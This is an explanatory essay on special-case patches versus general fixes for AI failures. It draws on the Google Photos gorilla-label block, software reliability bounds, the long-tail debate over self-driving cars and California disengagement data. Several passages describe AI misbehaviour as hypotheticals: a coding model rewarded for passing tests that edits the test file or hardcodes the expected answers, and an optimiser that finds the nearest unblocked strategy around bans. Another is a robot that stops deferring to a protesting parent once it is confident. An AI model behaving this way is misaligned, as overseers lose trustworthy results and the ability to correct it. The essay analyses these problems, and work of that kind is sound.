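# Special-case patches and general fixes for discovered AI failures

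## What separates a special-case patch from a general fix?

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. An image recogniser trains on labelled pictures and a chatbot trains on text, so when one fails, there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can block the reported failure, or they can look for its cause and change that.

A special-case patch handles one reported failure, or one named category, and leaves its cause in place. A general fix changes the cause in order to remove a whole failure class, meaning all the failures that share that cause, however different they look, including those that nobody has seen yet. A well-known failure of Google's photo app illustrates why these definitions are harder to apply than to state.

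### The Google Photos case

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, used image recognition to sort a user's pictures into labelled albums. In late June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that the app had filed pictures of him and a friend under "gorillas". According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, the other albums in the screenshot correctly grouped airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation ceremony.

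Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, apologised on Twitter and announced within days that the company had removed the gorilla label. Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) described this patch as at least a temporary solution. Zunger also promised longer-term work towards a general fix. According to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Google would look at "words to be careful about in photos of people" and at better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

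The temporary patch was still in place more than two years later, when the magazine Wired ran 40,000 images containing animals through the app. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reported that the app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It still found baboons, gibbons and marmosets, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". This suggests that Google had blocked words and that the underlying recogniser could still tell one primate from another. Google confirmed to Wired that several terms remained blocked. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* reported that, in the same tests, searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs, and only "afro" and "African" found Black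 people.

In 2023 The New York Times repeated the exercise with 44 images. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The sample was small, but if the two tests are comparable, Google had widened the patch since 2018, when baboons were searchable. A spokesman said that Google had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google now combines the older search with Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, so the 2023 result may not describe the current app.

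Apple's photo app had a similar gap. A user's post, *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019), reports that a search for "gorilla" returned nothing from a library that contained photos of gorillas. When The New York Times tried the search in 2023, the app matched only the word itself, on a pictured roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Whatever Apple had blocked, the app could still mistake a person for an animal. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding, among the dogs, a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian centenarian.

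So the patch worked as designed, but the fault it covered extended beyond one word. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, a separate labelling service, for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. For most of the cartoon characters he tried, darkening the skin was enough to change the label from human to animal. This makes it less likely that Google fixed the fault at its source, though it does not prove that the recogniser inside Google Photos had the same weakness.

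Research up to 2024 gives little evidence that better models would have removed the problem without anyone aiming at it. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, tested models that match pictures to words, among them OpenAI's CLIP and the newer BLIP-2. The models had to label faces from videos of more than 5,500 people, choosing among the 1,000 classes of a standard benchmark plus "people" and "face". The researchers counted a prediction as harmful when most of a model's top five labels came from a list of primates, pigs and cockroaches. On average this happened for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. The rates were high partly because nearly every available label was an object or an animal. BLIP-2 beat CLIP on ordinary benchmarks, and its harmful rates were below the average for both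 groups, at 44.5% and 6.7%. But its rate for people with the darkest skin was about seven times its rate for those with lighter skin, compared with about three times for CLIP. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that dehumanising labels for Black people grew worse as models and their training datasets became larger. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but general progress did not produce a general fix in the years when Google kept its block.

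There is still a reasonable case for the patch. It took effect almost at once, and it prevented the app from repeating that insult, which a better recogniser would only have made rarer. Few people need to search their own photos for gorillas, and one repetition would have hurt someone badly. The fair criticism is that the patch took the place of the longer-term work, or at least that eight years of such work had not made Google confident enough to remove the patch.

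### A scale with two measurements

Removing a label and rebuilding a recogniser look like opposites. Most fixes fall somewhere between them, and two properties settle where.

Special-case patches and general fixes differ partly in what triggers them. The narrowest fixes respond to a single input. In 2015, for example, a Google Photos user could already remove a wrong label from a picture by hand. Damien could not do this on his iPhone, so his only remedy was to delete the portrait. Wider fixes respond to a category, such as every picture that would otherwise receive the label "gorilla". The widest respond to a cause, such as a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training pictures.

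The other property is the fix's location in the system. The examples below are illustrations, except for the blocked label.

| Where the change sits | A narrow version | A broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the output | Never show the label "gorilla" | Demand more certainty before showing any label that could demean a person |
| Filter, a separate check on inputs or outputs | Block one known picture | Block any label that a second model judges insulting to the person shown |
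| System prompt, the standing instructions to a chatbot | Dictate the answer to one question | State the principle behind the answer |
| Training data | Add the reported photo with its correct label | Collect faces evenly across skin tones |
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns | Edit the response to one input | Retrain with a penalty for errors that fall mainly on one group |
| Architecture, the way the parts fit together | Add a detector for one object | Run a person detector before any animal recogniser |
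| Limits on where the system operates | Close one junction to a self-driving car | Keep the car off public roads in fog |

A change to training data can be as narrow as a rule, so the table is not a ranking from patches at the top to real fixes at the bottom. If Google had added Alciné's photo to its training data a thousand times with the label "people", the change would have been deep in the system but might have fixed nothing except that photo. Limits on operation, by contrast, can prevent many failures without making the system any more competent.

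Several real fixes fall between a special-case patch and a general fix. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google's labelling service labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it and a "tool" when the hand had a light overlay. Google apologised and, Kayser-Bril reports, now shows "gun" only when the software is highly certain. The change covers a category and leaves the association between dark skin and guns unchanged, but unlike the gorilla block, it keeps the label in use.

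*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives a stranger example. CLIP chooses from a list of labels that its user supplies. In one test, it put 4.9% of images of people into a non-human class such as "gorilla" or "animal". It made this error most often with people under 20, and it was also most likely to put them in crime-related classes. When the researchers added the label "child" to the list, without changing the model, both kinds of error fell drastically for the under-20s. The addition looks like a patch, but it addressed part of the cause, because the original list had no suitable label for a picture of a child.

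One change to Google's search results was closer to a special-case patch than a general fix. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that a search for "Black girls" returned a pornographic site as its first result. Such sites soon disappeared from the results for that phrase, but The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, later reported that Google had not fixed the underlying issue in its algorithms.

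What would work at the far end look like? Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, treat a failure as the product of bad training examples and try to find them. Let F be a set of observed failures with their correct answers, D the training data and C some part of D. Their measure of blame is

r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D),

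that is, how much more probable the correct answers would become if the model had never learned from C. Retraining for every possible C would take far too long, so they use a shortcut. They train the model a little further on the correct answers in F and look for old training examples that now seem less probable to it. Those examples conflict with the right answers, and the method then erases their influence from the model without retraining from scratch.

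Tanno and colleagues' method assumes that the fault lies in the data and does not address other causes. In the Google Photos case, the cause is uncertain. In 2015 Google blamed too few photos of Black people in its training set. Kayser-Bril suggests two other possible causes, prejudice among the people who tagged the pictures and models that nobody had optimised for fairness, and notes that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without an independent audit. According to Android Authority, Zunger said the software had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs. If the same fault caused both errors, the failure class was "people mistaken for animals", and more pictures of Black faces would have fixed only part of it. A claim that a fix is general therefore depends on a claim about the cause, and can be wrong if the cause is misidentified.

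### Five questions to ask of any fix

Tanno and colleagues define a successful repair as one that improves performance on the observed failures and similar future cases while maintaining performance elsewhere. Dividing "similar" cases more finely and accounting for adversaries expands this definition into five questions.

1. Does the fix stop the reported case?
2. Does it stop near variants, meaning inputs that differ slightly from the reported failure and call for the same treatment?
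3. Does it stop the rest of the failure class?
4. Does it spare correct behaviour? Correct behaviour that a fix breaks is collateral damage.
5. Does it survive an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it?

Google's patch passes the first question completely. It worked well on near variants of the photo, because no picture of a person could receive the label, but less well on near variants of the label, because "baboon" was still available in 2018. If the failure class is the misrecognition of dark-skinned people, the patch did little about it. It fails the fourth question by design, because real pictures of gorillas lost the label too. The fifth question hardly arises for a private photo library.

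The risk of side effects does not favour general fixes, because their side effects are often harder to see and predict than those of blocking a word such as "gorilla". *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) discusses why developers do not simply repair the failures they know about. It cites interviews by Holstein and colleagues, whose subjects often fixed one problem and then found the model failing in unrelated ways, and a study by Hopkins and Booth of practitioners who avoided updates for fear of breaking something. Cabrera and colleagues propose leaving the model alone for the time being and telling its users where it fails. In their experiments with 225 people, such warnings could raise the joint accuracy of person and model, because people corrected some of the model's failures themselves and relied on it more in the cases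 that carried no warning. The benefit was not universal and depended on how obvious the failures already were and whether people could correct an answer once they knew it was wrong.

### Where the next failure comes from

The same fix can deserve different verdicts depending on what produces the failures that follow it.

Often the inputs that cause failures simply come from the world, which does not react to fixes. Nobody began to take different photographs because Google had deleted a label. A case that engineers have fixed therefore stays fixed, but the world also has a long tail of very many situations that are each rare and together make up a substantial share of the risk. The portrait that Apple's software mistook for a dog was one of these. It was a black-and-white picture of a very old woman in a headscarf, with her head on a pillow and her dark skin deliberately set off against a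 white shirt. No engineer would have thought to list this case in advance. Whether fixing such cases one at a time can ever be enough depends on how the risk is spread among them.

An adversary reacts to a patch by looking for near variants of the failure it blocks, so those variants turn up first. A spammer whose message is blocked will reword it, and each patch reveals a little about what the filter looks for. Suppose someone had wanted to make Google Photos insult people in 2018. Ordinary errors might seldom have produced the label "baboon", but a person trying one primate after another would have found that gap in minutes.

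Optimisation can have a similar effect without an adversary. Training pushes a system toward whatever earns a high score, and a patch that blocks one way of earning it leaves the others available. For example, a programming model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to edit the test file. If its developers lock the file, further training may favour code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which is the same failure in another form. The reward causes this failure, so a general fix has to change what the reward measures. If the developers never train the model again after locking the file, training puts no new pressure on it, and its remaining failures come from the world or from an adversary. If training continues, tests of the patch done before the latest round are poor evidence about the resulting model.

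## When can fixing failures one at a time make a system safe?

When failures come from a world that does not react to fixes, whether fixing them one at a time can make a system safe depends on how many kinds of failure there are and how often each occurs. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving vehicles for about 30 years, showed this with two imaginary examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop.

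### Two fleets with the same record

Two hypothetical fleets of self-driving cars each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. Each fleet drives a billion test miles, and its engineers fix every surprise they see. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

Suppose a kind of failure happens at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. If we divide a journey of t miles into n short stretches, the chance of avoiding the failure on one stretch is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of avoiding it on all of them is about (1 − λt/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). For a billion miles, λt is 10 on the short list and 0.01 on the long list.

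| After a billion miles | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given kind is still unseen, e^(−λt) | 0.0045% | 99% |
| Kinds that the engineers have seen and fixed | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 of 100,000 |
| Expected rate of unsafe surprises | one per 22 billion miles | one per 1.01 million miles |

The engineers with the long list make ten times as many fixes, and every fix works, but their cars are only 1% safer. To cover their list as thoroughly as the other team covered its short one, they would have to drive a trillion miles.

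These figures assume that each kind of surprise needs its own fix, but a general fix could remove many kinds at once. Suppose the 100,000 kinds came from 100 causes, with 1,000 kinds per cause, and engineers could remove a cause as soon as they saw one of its effects. Each cause would then produce a surprise once per 100 million miles, and the arithmetic would be the same for the long list as for the short one.

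### A ceiling that needs only the number of faults

Engineers do not know how often each undiscovered fault will cause a failure. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on the failure rate that does not require this information. Bishop and Bloomfield restated the derivation in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002).

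A fault survives t miles of testing with probability e^(−λt), and if it survives, it adds λ to the failure rate. Its expected contribution is therefore λe^(−λt). Common faults contribute little because testing has almost certainly exposed them, and very rare faults contribute little because they hardly ever strike. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst fault to have is one that strikes about once per test. That fault contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. If there are N faults at the start, the expected failure rate after testing cannot exceed

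N/(et).

For the short list, this gives a ceiling of one surprise per 27 million miles. The expected rate is far lower because each fault occurs at ten times the worst-case rate, so testing finds it. For the long list, the ceiling is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is correct but useless because the fleet started at one per million miles. The ceiling drops below that starting rate only after 37 billion miles. At 100 billion miles, every fault on the long list has exactly the worst-case rate, so the ceiling and the expected rate are both one surprise per 2.7 million miles.

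Bishop and Bloomfield also calculated that a program may need up to 10N/e years of earlier use to reach the modest target of a 90% chance of running for a year without failure, where N is the number of faults it started with. That is about 3.7 years per initial fault. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtained a less pessimistic limit by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

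The ceiling depends on four assumptions: engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, no two faults cause the same failure, and the conditions of use stay the same. The last assumption often fails. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users later split their runs evenly between the two, the ceiling rises 17-fold. The paper also plots field data from a commercial switching system whose reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, possibly because it had moved from field trials to full service. The conditions of use also change when a self-driving fleet enters a new city.

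### How often will the next failure be new?

The number of faults is itself a guess, but a log of failures contains a clue to it. Count the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, takes the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind to be

n₁/n,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the total number of failures.

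The reasoning uses the same expression as Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling. The chance that a fault of rate λ strikes exactly once in t miles is λt·e^(−λt). Dividing by t gives λe^(−λt), which is the fault's rate times the chance that it is still undiscovered. The sum of this over all faults is the expected rate of failures from undiscovered kinds, and n₁/t estimates it, where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Dividing this estimate by the overall failure rate, n/t, gives n₁/n.

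Suppose Koopman's two fleets drive their billion miles and repair nothing until the end. Each logs about 1,000 failures, but the logs differ in how often each kind of failure repeats. On the short list, each kind appears about ten times, and probably none appears only once. On the long list, about 990 kinds appear once and about five appear twice, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 99%.

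A team that fixes each failure as soon as it appears loses this evidence, because every kind of failure then appears only once. It has to count repeats another way, such as by running the old software in simulation. The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind, which must be a group of failures that one fix would remove. If analysts file every missed pedestrian under "pedestrian", they will record many repeats and may conclude that they have seen nearly everything, even if a rider on the ground and a child in a yellow raincoat need different fixes.

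### Fixes that fail and fixes that do harm

The example so far assumes that every repair works completely. A testing handbook from CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, covers forecasts that include a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of a failure's rate that its fix removes. If each fix on the short list cut its failure's rate by 80% and nobody improved the fix later, the fleet would end with one surprise per five million miles instead of one per 22 billion. Almost all the remaining risk would come from failures that the engineers had already found and believed they had fixed.

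Bishop and Bloomfield account for slow diagnosis more simply. If each fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the ceiling becomes Nd/(et). A test with d = 4 therefore gives the same ceiling as a test a quarter as long in which each fault is corrected after its first failure.

Fixes that introduce new faults can do more damage, especially on the long list. Each successful fix there removes one surprise per 100 billion miles, and all 995 together remove slightly less than one per 100 million miles. One bad fix would cancel all of them if it introduced a fault as common as those on the short list.

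Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that a program's record before a fix does not show whether the fix was good. The cautious response is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free use since then. Bishop and Bloomfield quote a formula for this from Littlewood and Strigini. If a program has run for time T without failure, and all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is T/(T + t). A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without failure since its last fix therefore has only an even chance of driving another 100 million without one.

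### Rare faults in IBM's software

Data from conventional software show how risk is spread among faults. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses a command-and-control system during what it calls "heroic debugging". After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Running the system nearly twelve times as long had made it less than four times as reliable, because common faults tend to be found early. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk.

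Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known figures in 1984. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), they came from errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Littlewood reproduces the main table, which sorts the faults in nine products into eight classes by how often each fault would cause a problem. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each fault caused a problem about once in 5,000 years of running. Faults that each caused a problem about once in 19 months, the most frequent class, never made up more than 1.1% of a product's faults.

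The same table also supports the view that debugging can work, though people often cite these figures as proof that it is hopeless. Multiplying each class's share of faults by its failure rate gives its relative contribution to failures. In the first product, the most common 0.7% of faults caused about 42% of the failures, and the rarest third caused less than 1%. Fixing the most common 19% would have prevented about 94% of the failures.

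Ladkin describes the rare third as a third of customers' reports and concludes that testing can find, at most, the faults behind two-thirds of failures. But Littlewood's table counts faults, not reports, so that conclusion does not follow.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a few common faults early in a product's life. After that, he thought a typical user would do better to wait for a problem than to install every available fix, partly because the fixes introduced new faults. A 94% reduction may be enough for office software, but Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

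### Can anyone list the tail?

IBM's programs had a finite number of faults because they had a finite number of lines of code. Nothing similar limits the number of dangers on a city street, and people disagree about whether they could all be listed.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that fixing problems as they arise cannot work when most of the risk is in the long tail. He gives the example of a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law, with the probability of a claim of size x proportional to x^(−k) and k between 1 and 2. The average claim is infinite, even though each individual claim is finite. The insurer learns to prevent the fires that used to come once a year, and then those that came once a decade. This eliminates 95% of the fires, but the expected loss is still infinite. Wentworth also considers a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause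 a failure. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. There are only about 1.2 billion different sets of six, but that is still far too many to fix one by one.

Critics made two good objections. The first was that an insurer cannot lose more than the value of everything it insures, so its expected loss is finite. Wentworth accepted this and based his case instead on large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. The second was that a trillion failures could be possible without being likely. Real self-driving failures looked more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. In the terms above, Wentworth had estimated N but said little about λ.

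In another exchange, a critic pointed out that the big technology companies build enormously complex software by releasing buggy code and fixing it. Wentworth replied that their products are still full of bugs, and that the companies could not have survived if even one bug in a hundred had killed someone. The critic answered that a product becomes useful once its failure rate falls below some threshold, and that testing and repair may reach that threshold in some fields and not in others. That seems right, so judging whether this approach is enough in a given field requires measuring whether the failure rate has fallen below the threshold.

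Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), executives at Mobileye, which sells self-driving technology, are more optimistic. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they describe the long tail as huge but "enumerable". But their account of why ordinary training is slow is discouraging. If a driving model's error falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of training samples, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million requires 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

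They trace that small exponent to the long tail itself. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common scenario is proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. A larger β means a thinner tail. If the right action is also somewhat uncertain, they report, the exponent is

(β − 1)/2β,

which is 0.1 when β is 1.25.

A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. With n samples, the random noise in what a model learns is of order 1/√n, so the model can't learn scenarios whose share of the data is smaller than that. It therefore learns scenarios up to about i = n^(1/2β), and the remaining scenarios make up roughly i^(1−β), or n^(−(β−1)/2β), of driving. If one sighting were enough for a perfect fix, as in Koopman's examples, a scenario would need a share of only about 1/n and the exponent would double. With β at 1.25, cutting the remaining risk tenfold would then take 100,000 times as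 much driving instead of ten billion times as much, which is still far too much to rely on waiting for failures to turn up on the road.

Mobileye's answer is to search for failures and to treat each one as an example of a scenario. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a rider lying in the road after a fall hardly affects it, even if the car gets that scene wrong every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise the error on the worst scenario instead:

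min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s is a named scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", G(s) supplies many variations of it, and ℓ measures how far the model's output f_θ(x) is from the correct answer y. Averaging within each scenario protects the method from single mislabelled pictures, which can disrupt older methods that focus on the worst individual examples.

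An AI agent called Meteor looks for the scenarios. In one example, it examines a pedestrian the driving model missed and suggests that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together. It then searches millions of hours of recorded driving for similar cases, such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the model does significantly worse than average on these cases, Meteor passes them on for training. When there isn't enough real footage, a generative model makes more. This is much broader than a special-case patch, since a single missed pedestrian can lead to training on pedestrians whose legs are hidden.

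The post gives no measurements of how much safer any of this makes a car, and its authors have a product to sell. Their claim that the tail can be enumerated is also partly true by definition, because they define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, so a failure that nobody can put into words does not appear on the list. A low error on the worst known scenario also does not limit the total risk from scenarios that Meteor has not found.

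Also in 2026, Koopman took the opposite view in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He argued that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, partly because ordinary things combine in ways that change their meaning. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post of a stop sign at a junction, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The training data may include many people, poles and stop signs but no examples of this difference.

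Koopman adds that retraining on a known edge case may not work. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo, a robotaxi company, train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which the whole driving task is trained together and learned errors are hard to locate. He thinks developers need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, but that this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, he notes, robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help with unfamiliar situations.

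Both sides agree that rare situations are extremely numerous, but they disagree about how many of them one fix can cover. If training on "worker holding a stop sign" teaches a model to identify who controls the sign, that one entry on Mobileye's list covers thousands of Koopman's combinations. If the model learns only to recognise orange vests, those combinations remain unsolved. Koopman wrote in his 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations would help, but that cars must also detect when they encounter something unexpected.

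Another way to shorten the list is to restrict where the system works. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) make this argument about language models. They show that if a domain keeps producing failures that no earlier fix covers, no finite set of fixes can cover them all. This result describes the worst case, and they acknowledge that the uncovered failures might be so rare that they hardly matter. They argue that a narrow deployment, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction with fixed tools and a fixed standard of acceptance, may have a finite list of failures.

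In their model, the number of failure types discovered grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, until the catalogue is complete. At the rate they assume, developers must observe about 15 times as many failures to find five more types, and about 220 times as many to find ten more. They estimate that with a catalogue of 17 types, five fixes are enough to halve the error rate on difficult decisions. By the same formula, cutting that rate to a tenth takes 13 fixes and cutting it to a hundredth takes all 17, so a demanding safety target requires fixing nearly the whole catalogue.

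The evidence that real catalogues are this short is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two error types accounted for 86% of failures on a programming test. One was "AssertionError", which often means only that the program gave a wrong answer. Many unrelated mistakes can produce it, and no single fix would remove them all. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this gap between labels and underlying causes, and call the finite catalogue a modelling assumption. They also warn that a change of users, tools or source material can create a different catalogue. Restricting the domain therefore helps only if operators also prevent such changes.

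### When the system searches for a way round

The calculations above all treat a fixed failure as gone. That assumption fails for a system that searches for the highest-scoring way to reach a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose decision rule ranks X as the best action. The designers dislike X and add a penalty P to exclude it. The system may then choose X′, the action most similar to X that does not trigger P.

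One of the page's examples is a system whose goal is to produce human happiness. Suppose its designers find that it plans to give everyone a euphoric drug, and they ban that drug. A slightly different drug would score almost as well. If they ban all drugs, the system might instead use a device that stimulates the same part of the brain.

Patching progresses very differently here than it does with Koopman's short list. Suppose that 100 harmful strategies score higher than the best acceptable one, and that the system always picks the top-scoring strategy available. After 99 successful patches, it still does something harmful every time. The hundredth patch solves the problem completely, but the results of the first 99 would not have shown that a solution was close. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling does not apply, because blocking one failure makes another more likely.

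The argument assumes that the goal is still wrong after the patch, that the system searches widely enough to find the neighbouring strategies, and that those strategies are harmful too. A program that chooses among a few dozen permitted actions may have no harmful alternatives left after a few bans. However, *Nearest unblocked strategy* warns that a system with no visible problems today may become unsafe as its abilities increase and new strategies become available to it. Yudkowsky's alternative is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not, but this rules out useful actions that nobody thought to approve.

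Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, looks instead at what a system could learn from its patches. A ban on breaking one vase is a poor rule, but a series of such bans is evidence about what people want to protect. One commenter on the post objected that the problem is less severe in practice because the people who write patches know their systems well enough to make the patches semi-general. That may be true of the chatbots the commenter had in mind, but it is less reassuring for a system that can find strategies its designers have not imagined.

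Assistance games take the learning idea further by giving the system the goal of satisfying a person whose wishes it does not yet know. Stuart Russell's research centre, CHAI, promotes these designs. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a babysitting robot that is about to take the children to the park when their mother barricades the door and shouts at it to stop. A robot with a fixed goal and a ban on using that door might look for a window. In an assistance game, the robot treats her protest as evidence that she does not want the children to go, so it gives up the plan and has no reason to look for another exit. The objection behind the phrase "fully-updated deference" is that this works only while the robot is uncertain about what she wants. Once it has concluded that it knows, further shouting gives it no reason to stop, and if its conclusion is wrong, she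 has to block the exits again.

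## What happened when self-driving car companies fixed reported failures?

Self-driving cars give patching a fairer chance than systems under attack do, because other road users aren't looking for ways around each fix. Companies have also been fixing driving failures for long enough to leave a public record. For test cars with a safety driver, that record is mainly reports to the state of California. The record for driverless cars covers traffic violations, crashes and recalls, and much of it concerns Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

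### From a takeover to a new release

Companies usually discover a test car's failures when the car leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. The safety driver takes the wheel, either because the software warns that it cannot continue or because the driver decides that it should not. The car keeps a recording of its sensor data and how the software interpreted it.

Engineers play the recording back to find which part of the system failed. The car may have missed a cyclist, or detected the cyclist but predicted the wrong path, or predicted the right path but left too little room. Each failure needs a different fix, such as new training images or a new rule about distance. The engineers also estimate what would have happened if nobody had taken over, since many takeovers prevent an awkward stop at most.

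Next, engineers run the changed software on the same recording. They can alter the scene, for example by making the cyclist faster, to test similar situations, and they can run a library of older scenes to check whether the change caused new problems. Replay is limited because the people in a recording can't react to the car's new behavior. If the new software brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind does not respond. Engineers therefore have to simulate the other road users, and the reliability of the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the new version passes, the company releases it to a few cars and then to the rest.

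Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use an older engineering name for this cycle, a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. They treat retraining as a repair that should lower the rate of failures per mile. They warn that evidence from one version of a system may not hold for the next.

In 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's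 path. Uber later replayed the recording through revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

That is good evidence about one crash but only weak evidence about future ones. Uber's design did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, which is common in any city. Takeovers alone might not have exposed this gap, because each time a safety driver brakes for a jaywalker it looks like an ordinary disengagement, and somebody has to notice that these disengagements share a cause.

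### What California's disengagement records show

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has run a testing programme since 2014, and since December 2017 companies have had to report the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses four companies' reports for the two years to November 2019, which cover 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles.

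Pan and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2026 with a simple model. If a company drives x miles in month t, the expected number of disengagements is

x · e^(α + βt),

where α sets the starting rate and β is the monthly change in its logarithm. A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. The ranges in the last column follow from their estimates and margins of error.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate (95% range) |
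|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Cruise's rate fell by about 80% between the first month and the last, if the model is right. Pony AI's fell even faster, but Hong and colleagues note that two cars with very low mileage accounted for all its disengagements in the first 200 days. Its high starting rate and steep fall therefore depend heavily on those two cars. There was no clear trend at Waymo or Zoox.

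Whether Waymo's rate fell depends on how the scatter in its figures is treated. Hong and colleagues earlier fitted a curve showing the rate roughly halving, from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance would produce, and they widened the margin of error to match. That margin includes a halving over two years, but also a slight rise.

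It is hard to tell whether the clear falls in disengagement rates at Cruise and Pony AI mean that their cars became safer. A disengagement depends on a human decision, so a nervous driver produces more of them than a relaxed one in the same car, and dangerous behaviour that the driver doesn't notice isn't counted. The data also leave out speed and type of street. A company can lower its rate by fixing faults or by moving its tests to easier roads, and differences in roads make companies hard to compare. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, which may explain part of its high rate.

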